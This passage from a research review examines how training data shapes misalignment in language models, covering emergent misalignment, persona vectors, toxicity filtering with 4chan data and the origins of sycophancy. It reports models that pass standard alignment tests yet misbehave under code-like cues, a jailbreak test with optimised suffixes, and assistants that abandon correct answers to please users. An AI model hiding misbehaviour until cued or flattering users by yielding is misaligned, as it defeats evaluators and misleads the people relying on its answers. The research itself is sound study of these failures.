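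This correlation is weaker evidence for coherence than it seems. The datasets included clean ones, which naturally got low ratings and caused little misbehaviour, and ones the researchers had designed to teach a specific fault. None consisted of random errors. The correlation therefore shows that a language model can recognise data with a strong bad tendency, but it doesn't directly compare deliberate-looking errors with an equal number of random ones.

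Other comparisons support the same conclusion but don't settle it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, some of which were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. But models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers scored as incoherent and replaced with new samples, so these models may have seemed less misaligned than they were. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports a similar result for facts in small models, where consistent errors did more harm than varied ones.

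### Good data can hide the bad behaviour

Mixing in more good data can stop a model from giving misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but not always to questions that resemble the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy with 6,000 recipes, some for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless and without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. When the questions mentioned the sea, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time if the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time if the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

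The effect was much stronger with insecure code. The researchers mixed the original insecure answers with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to answer inside a Python template.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
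| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the template, some misaligned answers appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. The mixture had evidently taught the models to behave badly in contexts that looked like code and well elsewhere, which fits both parts of the training data better than a single character would. Thresholds measured with standard questions can therefore be far too high.

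Good examples reduced misalignment much more when they came after the bad ones than when they were mixed in with them. When the researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template. That is still about ten times its rate without the template, but far below the 22.3% for a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were bad. This is mildly reassuring about bad text in pretraining, because post-training always comes later.

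However, bad text on the web contains many cues to its source, since an abusive forum looks nothing like an encyclopedia. A model trained on such text could therefore pass the usual alignment tests and still behave badly when a prompt resembles the source. Dubiński and colleagues raise this possibility for pretraining, but all their experiments used fine-tuning.

### Tracing the character back to pretraining

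If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already knew, traces of it should be present earlier. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in 17 saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from different points in pretraining. They studied four traits, which were malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. For each trait they had the model continue texts about a character who shows it, and texts about a character who shows the opposite. The difference between the average internal states gives a direction for the trait, known as a persona vector:

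$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Some traits developed later than others. The vector for malice reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

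Adding the early vectors to the finished assistant still pushed its answers towards the trait, even though post-training had changed the model a great deal. Preference training weakened the malice vector's effect more than any other stage, but no stage removed it. The vectors also kept changing during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

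A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results, except that malice vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

These experiments support one part of the persona account, that the character exists before fine-tuning. They don't show that a base model tends to act as that character, since any model that can write a convincing villain needs some internal representation of villainy. The experiments also don't identify which documents create the vectors.

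Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for such documents. They fine-tuned four open models (7 to 27 billion parameters) on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then found internal components that caused misalignment when strengthened, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single component produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

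They next ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly each one activated these components on average. The pages came from the data for Olmo 3, because the four models' own training data are not public. Several kinds of document came out on top:

- stories and fan pages about villains, manipulation and dark role-play
- texts about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who present harm as self-defence
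- sarcastic, mocking or cynical writing on almost any subject
- texts about getting around rules and restrictions

Many were blog and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. Pornographic pages rarely activated the components, but those that did, for example through themes of coercion, activated them strongly.

Little of this is low-quality text in the usual sense. An abuse survivor's testimony or a well-written novel with a cruel narrator could activate a "villain" component. A filter for noise or clickbait would keep both, and one that removed them would discard valuable writing.

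The ranking shows only that these pages activate the components, not that they created them. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on the highest-ranking pages for three of the components. They had a language model write a matching question for each page and tidy the text without changing its content or tone. This training caused little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the pages, the rate reached about 10% in Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than 10% incoherent answers. Similar pairs based on randomly chosen pages produced a rate of about 4%, so the content of the pages made a difference.

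The synthetic pairs may have worked better because of their form or because of the style of model-written text, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues found a related result, that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Models may learn the character from villainous text on the web, then learn to associate it with the assistant from examples written as an assistant's answers. Testing the first half of that idea directly would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

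## Toxic text: a more toxic base model that may be easier to correct

Developers have long removed insults, threats and hate speech from training data, on the reasonable assumption that a model learns to produce the kind of text it is trained on. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested what else this filtering changes. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected versions of two public datasets, including C4.

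### Two filters with different effects

The researchers tested quality and toxicity filters separately. Their quality filter scored each page by how closely it resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter used Perspective API, a public classifier trained on online comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. They tried several cut-offs for each filter, and also a reversed version that removed the best-scoring pages.

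They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and to recognise toxic statements, and separately measured how often it continued a prompt with toxic text. The table gives the percentage changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Text left | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
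| Toxicity, medium | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Toxicity, reversed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Quality, reversed | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic generation, but the model became slightly worse at answering questions and at recognising toxicity. Quality filtering made the model better at answering questions, but its writing became more toxic. One possible reason is that well-written text can still be toxic. Books scored high on quality but were the most toxic source in the study, since novels contain swearing and sex. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages made generation more toxic too.

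The smaller differences may be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4, with scores of 91.2 and 93.1 on the same test of recognising offensive statements. The 5.2% loss in recognition is less likely to be chance, though it comes mostly from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers. On DynaHate's last round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

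The strictest toxicity filter also removed 39% of the text, so the model may have answered questions worse partly because it had less to learn from. But the strictest quality filter removed even more text without lowering the question-answering score.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

These models had no training to make them less toxic, but developers usually correct a model before releasing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how toxic a model remains after correction. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on C4 text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive content. They held the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the datasets grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using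 different random seeds.

Adding 4chan data hardly changed capability. MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. For this test the researchers compared models after equal numbers of training tokens, so those with more 4chan had seen less C4. The 1.6-point gain is small for models that score not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. It is safer to conclude that the 4chan posts did no harm than that they helped. The models got steadily better at recognising toxic statements, which agrees with the earlier filter experiments.

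The base model's behaviour changed much more. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, the model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31.2 to 46.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities and other groups, it rose from 41.4 to 49.5. Loss on ordinary web text rose only from 2.60 to 2.62. Neither loss nor MMLU reflected the change in toxicity, a possibility raised by the capacity explanation for junk data.

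### Why toxicity might become easier to suppress

Like malice and the other persona traits, toxicity seems to correspond to a direction in a model's internal state. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for a concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of the concept, scaled to length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value matters because opposite directions are as hard to separate as identical ones.

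Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three concepts: toxicity, religion and medicine. If it spreads them evenly, at 0°, 60° and 120°, every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5, so each concept's entanglement is 0.5. If it instead puts toxicity at 90°, religion at 10° and medicine at −10°, toxicity is 80° from religion and 100° from medicine, so its entanglement is only 0.17.

A developer can suppress toxicity as Wang and colleagues suppressed the toxic persona, by subtracting a multiple $\alpha$ of its direction from the internal state $h$. This also changes the state's position along any other concept's direction $v_j$:

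$$v_j \cdot (h - \alpha v_{\text{tox}}) = v_j \cdot h - \alpha\,(v_j \cdot v_{\text{tox}})$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the position along the toxicity direction falls by 2 in both arrangements. The position along the religion direction changes by 1 in the even arrangement but by only 0.35 in the second, so the model's writing about religion should suffer less there. But the second arrangement also puts religion and medicine only 20° apart, with an entanglement of 0.94, so the model can barely distinguish them.

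Li and colleagues suggest that a concept rare in the training data has to share its direction with more common ones, and that more text about it gives it a clearer direction of its own. They tested this in a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional internal state and 12 patterns to represent. Patterns rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell to about the average as the researchers added more examples of them.

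In the Olmo models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the output of each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. These classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without any, and more of the heads reached high accuracy. This shows that toxicity had become easier to detect inside the model, but not that its direction overlapped less with other concepts, because the researchers did not measure entanglement in these models.

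### Toxicity after correction

Inference-time intervention, also called steering, uses these classifiers to find the 30 attention heads that best separate toxic from harmless text. As the model generates text, the method shifts the output of those heads away from the toxic side by an amount the developer chooses.

The researchers also tried prompting the model for respectful text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training with a method called DPO. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. Lower is better for all the scores, and the loss indicates how much the correction reduced general ability.

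| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | Loss, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
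| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

After every correction method, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased again but stayed below the clean model's level. Preference training gave a similar curve, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 at shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, so the best share was 10% to 15%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the curve was nearly flat.

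The steering results look less impressive given how much steering raised the loss. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61, which means that the probability it typically gave to the actual next token fell by almost half. The same setting raised the clean model's loss by only 0.28. If toxicity were less entangled in the 10% model, suppressing it should have raised that model's loss by less than the clean model's. But the same setting may not shift both models by the same amount.

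Comparing corrections that result in a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 10% model gave a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 2.88. At these settings, the 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so the evidence is mixed at this level of loss. However, weak steering of the 10% model gave lower toxicity on both tests than medium steering of the clean model, and a lower loss.

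The preference training results are better evidence for the claim than the steering results. Preference training raised the loss of both models by 0.11, and it left the 10% model less toxic by a wide margin on both tests. It is also a standard part of post-training, unlike steering.

### Other explanations and missing tests

The experiment used one small model and very little text. The largest K2 model processed almost 700 times as many tokens in pretraining as the 10% model. Larger models may need a different share of toxic text, or learn the concept well enough from much less of it. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

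4chan is an extreme source and C4 is unusually clean, so the experiments compare almost no toxic text with a substantial amount. An ordinary web crawl already contains some toxic text. The results are therefore better evidence against removing every toxic page than for adding 4chan to a normal dataset.

It's also unclear whether the posts helped because they were toxic. Unlike C4, 4chan is informal, argumentative and full of slang, and the models trained on it had more training text in total. A control run with the same number of posts from a friendly forum would separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

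All the toxicity scores for generated text come from Perspective API, which measures whether a text is offensive, not whether it makes sense. Strong steering could lower the score by making the model less coherent, and the large increase in loss suggests that this may have happened. This is less of a concern for weak steering and preference training, which raised the loss much less.

Toxic language is only one alignment problem. The researchers also tested resistance to misuse, using 200 harmful requests with added strings of text optimised to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be chance. Even if the difference is real, the steered 10% model was so degraded that it may have failed to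 comply because it could no longer write a usable answer.

Someone could also remove the correction, and without it the 10% model is more toxic than the clean one. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off steering. Preference training is harder to undo, but the researchers didn't test whether the 10% model's advantage after that training would survive further fine-tuning.

### Later experiments with more training

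No one appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model, but several groups have tested related ideas. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, then post-trained them with fine-tuning and DPO on data that included many safety examples. Their bad text made up about 1% of the training data and consisted of model-written documents about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave, rather than abusive text.

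In the misalignment test, the model was given a description of a situation and had to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often it chose the bad one. For the figures after post-training, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Ordinary text without most AI-related pages | 30.9% | 27.7% |
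| Ordinary text plus bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad-AI documents only in midtraining | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad-AI documents only after midtraining | 73.5% | 42.6% |

When the documents were present throughout training, the base model was worse than the ordinary one but the post-trained model was better, as with 4chan. When they appeared only at the end, the model was still worse after post-training. A developer therefore can't count on post-training to turn bad text into an advantage.

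Late exposure alone doesn't explain the difference, because the model trained on the documents throughout was also trained on them in midtraining. It differed in having trained on another 5 billion tokens of them earlier. The experiment can't show whether the early timing or the larger amount mattered. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, and they note that this model unexpectedly became less misaligned at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on the bad documents.

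The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and the model trained on ordinary text was the most inclined to choose an answer by its position in the list. They averaged over both orders of the options, so this habit moves its score towards 50%, and part of its 33.5% may reflect the habit rather than misalignment.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether a model is safer if it never reads harmful text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model saw only safe pages. The others also saw harmful pages that a language model had rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals. They began seeing these rewritten pages at the start of training, or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe pages was the least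 safe base model. After instruction tuning, the models that began reading the rewritten pages partway through training were the safest.

This supports the idea that a model benefits from learning what harmful content is, but it doesn't show that the content has to be raw. None of the models read the harmful pages in their original form, so the warnings and refusals could account for the whole benefit. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, went further by rewriting toxic text to remove the toxicity, but they tested this only by fine-tuning existing models.

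Sam and colleagues also found a result that complicates the proposed mechanism. Models trained on the rewritten pages from the start separated safe from unsafe text most clearly in their internal states, but they weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. They were the safest when the researchers added a search procedure that discarded continuations the model rated as likely to be harmful. A clear internal distinction may thus help mainly when the correction method uses it directly, as steering does.

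Training on bad text may matter less when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge. They hid the medical tokens in the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. A model trained after whole medical documents were removed from its data did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

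They suggest that a model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text often uses familiar words and is toxic only in context. Another of their tests supports this. The filtered models distinguished medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they struggled to tell neurology text from infectious disease text, both of which were unfamiliar.

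## Sycophancy: which stage of training it comes from

Models pick up toxic language from their pretraining text, but the usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers introduce it by accident in the last stages of training. If that is right, cleaner web text would do little to prevent it. Several groups tested this explanation in 2026 on open models with published versions from different stages of training, and they disagree about how sycophantic a base model already is.

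### The usual account

If the raters who compare answers for preference training tend to like those that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence. It found sycophancy in five leading assistants, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026). In a set of Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's views was also one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

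Preference training amplifies a tendency that the model already has. In the standard theory, if agreeing answers earn $b$ more reward than disagreeing ones, the ideal result of training is

$$\text{odds of agreeing after} = \text{odds of agreeing before} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose the factor $e^{b/\beta}$ is 3. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time will then agree 43% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 3%. So even if raters do reward agreement, the result depends on what earlier stages taught.

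Early evidence suggested that pretraining contributes to sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. But in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of these tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

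### Three model families, tested after each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) at every major stage. They used three tests:

- The rebuttal test asks questions in mathematics and medicine. When the model answers correctly, a message argues for a wrong answer, and the score is the share of such messages after which the model answers wrongly.
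- In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. A score of 50% is neutral.
- The social test uses requests for advice, statements with questionable assumptions, and posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another model checks whether the answer validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

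| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
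| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Agreement with opinions rose from about 72% in the base models to 92–94% in the final ones. Social sycophancy rose from 41–53% to 74–87%. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

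The 92% figure overstates how close the fine-tuned models are to the later ones, because a neutral score on the opinion test is 50%, not zero. Measured as the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's score after fine-tuning was 83% of its later score. OLMo 3's largest increase on that test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause of sycophancy in these models, but fine-tuning isn't always the main cause either.

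Fine-tuning had its clearest effect on the social test, where it mostly changed the tone of the answers. Among OLMo 3's coherent answers to requests for advice, the share that validated the user's feelings rose from 47% to 84%. The share that accepted the user's assumptions was already 94% in the base model and fell to 90%. People who answered the same requests validated the user 19% of the time, so the assistants are much warmer than people. But a sympathetic answer can still contain good advice, so part of the validation score measures style.

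Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of sycophancy, using an internal direction for it much like a persona vector. Fine-tuning examples activated this direction about as strongly as preference examples did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This is weak evidence that sycophancy comes mainly from fine-tuning. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consisted of mathematics problems about named people, such as a father taking three children to a swimming pool, so the direction may respond to cheerful subjects as well as to flattery. Preference training also depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, not on their average, and in all three model families the preferred answers activated the direction more.

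The researchers acknowledge that many of the fine-tuning answers came from frontier models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears at the fine-tuning stage could therefore have come from those models' preference training.

### Deferring to a claim and giving up an answer

Yao and colleagues argue that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the versions trained from it. They measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a claim moved it:

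$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap before the claim} - \text{gap after the claim}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap in log probability between the two answers. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The gap is 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes the answer. If the finished assistant gives the same answers 95% and 1%, the gap is 4.6, and even a push of 3 doesn't change the answer. The assistant therefore changes its answer less often than the base model, although the claim moves it twice as far.

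Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Putting a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question raised the probability of B. The base models also deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and they ranked sources in much the same order as the assistants trained from them. Across the lineages and question sets, ten such comparisons gave 200 cases, and the base model and its assistant favored the same source in 196 of them.

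However, much of this effect comes from mentioning an answer rather than from deference. On MMLU, noting that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the base models, an endorsement by the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of the mention. Post-training raised this increment to between two and four units in three lineages and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 models.

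The base models mostly kept their correct answers when challenged. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly each model held its answer. The three base models they could measure gave up 20% or less of their answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest. The released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Tülu 3 gave up the most answers after fine-tuning, and fewer after preference training. OLMo 2 gave up more answers with each stage of training.

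When the reply named another answer, the assistants switched even more often, on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed 12% to 52% of answers. In several assistants, firmly held answers changed almost as often as others after the reply, which looks more like compliance than a reasonable response to evidence.

### Why the results for base models conflict

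In the rebuttal test, the base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, while the base models that Yao and colleagues challenged mostly kept theirs. Differences between the tests can explain much of this gap.

Yang and colleagues' rebuttals to correct answers all named a specific wrong answer, and three of the four versions added a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or a fake citation. Half of the rebuttals came before the question, so they tested whether the model would defer to a claim in the prompt, not whether it would give up its own answer. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 base model, which is the starting point for Tülu 3. It yielded to 59% of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals. In the other study, it switched on about half of the questions when the user's reply named an alternative, but rarely under the bare challenge. The results for this model are therefore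 close when the messages are similar.

The layout of the prompt may matter too. For base models without a chat format, Yang and colleagues ended the transcript with the label "Revised Answer:", which could make a model that continues text more likely to produce a different answer. Yao and colleagues instead used the finished assistant's chat format, which is unfamiliar to base models, so neither layout is neutral.

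Both groups also had to discard malformed answers. Yao and colleagues counted only replies that still gave a letter, which removed OLMo 2's base model from the challenge test. In the social test, Yang and colleagues kept only 15% to 48% of the base models' answers, depending on the model and dataset. This raised the base models' average scores by about 10 to 16 points compared with counting every answer. Filtering may leave a larger share of replies that resemble an assistant's. If so, the base scores overstate how sycophantic these models usually are.

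Finally, a base model may change its first answer even without pressure. The rebuttal test counts any wrong second answer as yielding, even if it isn't the one the user proposed, and it has no neutral reply for comparison. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested a neutral reply by writing a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then having the user remark only on having looked at the question again. At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict with a probability of 46%. The model hadn't produced the verdict itself, so this figure doesn't estimate the error in the rebuttal test, but it shows how unstable a base model's second answer can be.

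One remaining conflict comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a fake earlier reply. Four of five base models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. Weakly held answers can't explain this, since they should make base models switch more often. But the comparison uses the number of switches, and the base models received the same prompts as the post-trained models. A base model that answered few questions correctly in that format would have had few correct answers to switch from.

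### When preference training does add sycophancy

Yang and colleagues found that preference training had little effect on OLMo 3 7B in the rebuttal test, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in the same model. The study used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model it tested answered correctly, followed by eleven different challenges, none of which named another answer. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. A test that starts at 12% leaves more room for an increase than one that starts at 60%, and a challenge that names no other answer isolates the behaviour that post-training seems to add.

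The cause was not human approval. In about half of the preference pairs, a large model (Qwen3 32B) had written the preferred answer and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) the rejected answer. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the student's rate rose with

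$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the writers of the chosen and rejected answers give in. This ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation between students.

The pairs looked harmless. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most suspicious did not reduce sycophancy. A filter for flattering text would therefore have missed the problem.

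This doesn't happen with every training recipe. Tülu 3's preference data came from a wider pool of models, and all three groups found that its preference training slightly reduced the model's tendency to give up correct answers.

### Whether an early version predicts the final model

Huang and Cai followed 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. They asked each version about short moral accounts and planted each of the two possible verdicts in turn as its answer, so every version started from the same answers. They then compared the effect of a user's contrary opinion with that of a neutral remark.

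In most lineages, the models already yielded to a contrary opinion before post-training, but the behaviour appeared at different points. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first published version. In OLMo 3 7B, a contrary opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining stage, and by 59 points only 2,000 steps into midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. The typical change from base to final model was 11 points, up or down.

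These results seem to fit poorly with the finding that base models keep their answers when challenged. Part of the reason may be that the verdicts were planted, and a model is less likely to keep an answer it didn't generate. Also, unlike a bare challenge, a contrary opinion includes the other verdict.

The average says little about which questions a model will yield on. Huang and Cai tested whether an earlier version's pattern of yielding across 240 questions predicted the final model's pattern. They first allowed for how the earlier version answered without pressure, then measured

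$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{prediction error with the earlier pattern}}{\text{prediction error without it}}$$

so that 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing and 1 means it removes all the remaining error. For base models the median was 0.03, and the highest value was 0.31. Preference-trained versions usually predicted most of the final pattern. For Tülu 3 8B, its own preference-trained version removed 85% of the remaining error, while a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%.

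When researchers use base models to compare two training datasets, the base models could give in to users equally often and the finished assistants could still fail on different questions. However, for a group of OLMo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning, the base model predicted much better which questions they failed on.

### Where sycophancy starts and what worse text does to it

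Even if sycophancy begins in pretraining, worse text doesn't necessarily cause more of it. The stage-by-stage studies can't isolate the effect of quality, because they compare models whose data also differ in format, purpose and amount. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a persona direction for sycophancy very early in pretraining, but that direction isn't a measure of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether worse text makes models more sycophantic.

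A brief search found no experiment that varies the quality of pretraining text and then measures sycophancy, though one may exist. The brain rot experiment tested agreeableness, a different trait, and one kind of junk data raised the score while the other lowered it.

There is at least as much indirect evidence that sycophancy comes from polished text as from junk. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 was the only base model that readily followed misleading cues, and it did so even more often than its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may have contributed, though they couldn't test this. In OLMo 3, yielding rose sharply when instruction data was introduced, not when the text got worse, although Huang and Cai could not isolate the cause. Blank and colleagues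 found that larger, more capable models were often more sycophantic, so a developer who picks the best available model to write preferred answers may also pick a sycophantic one.

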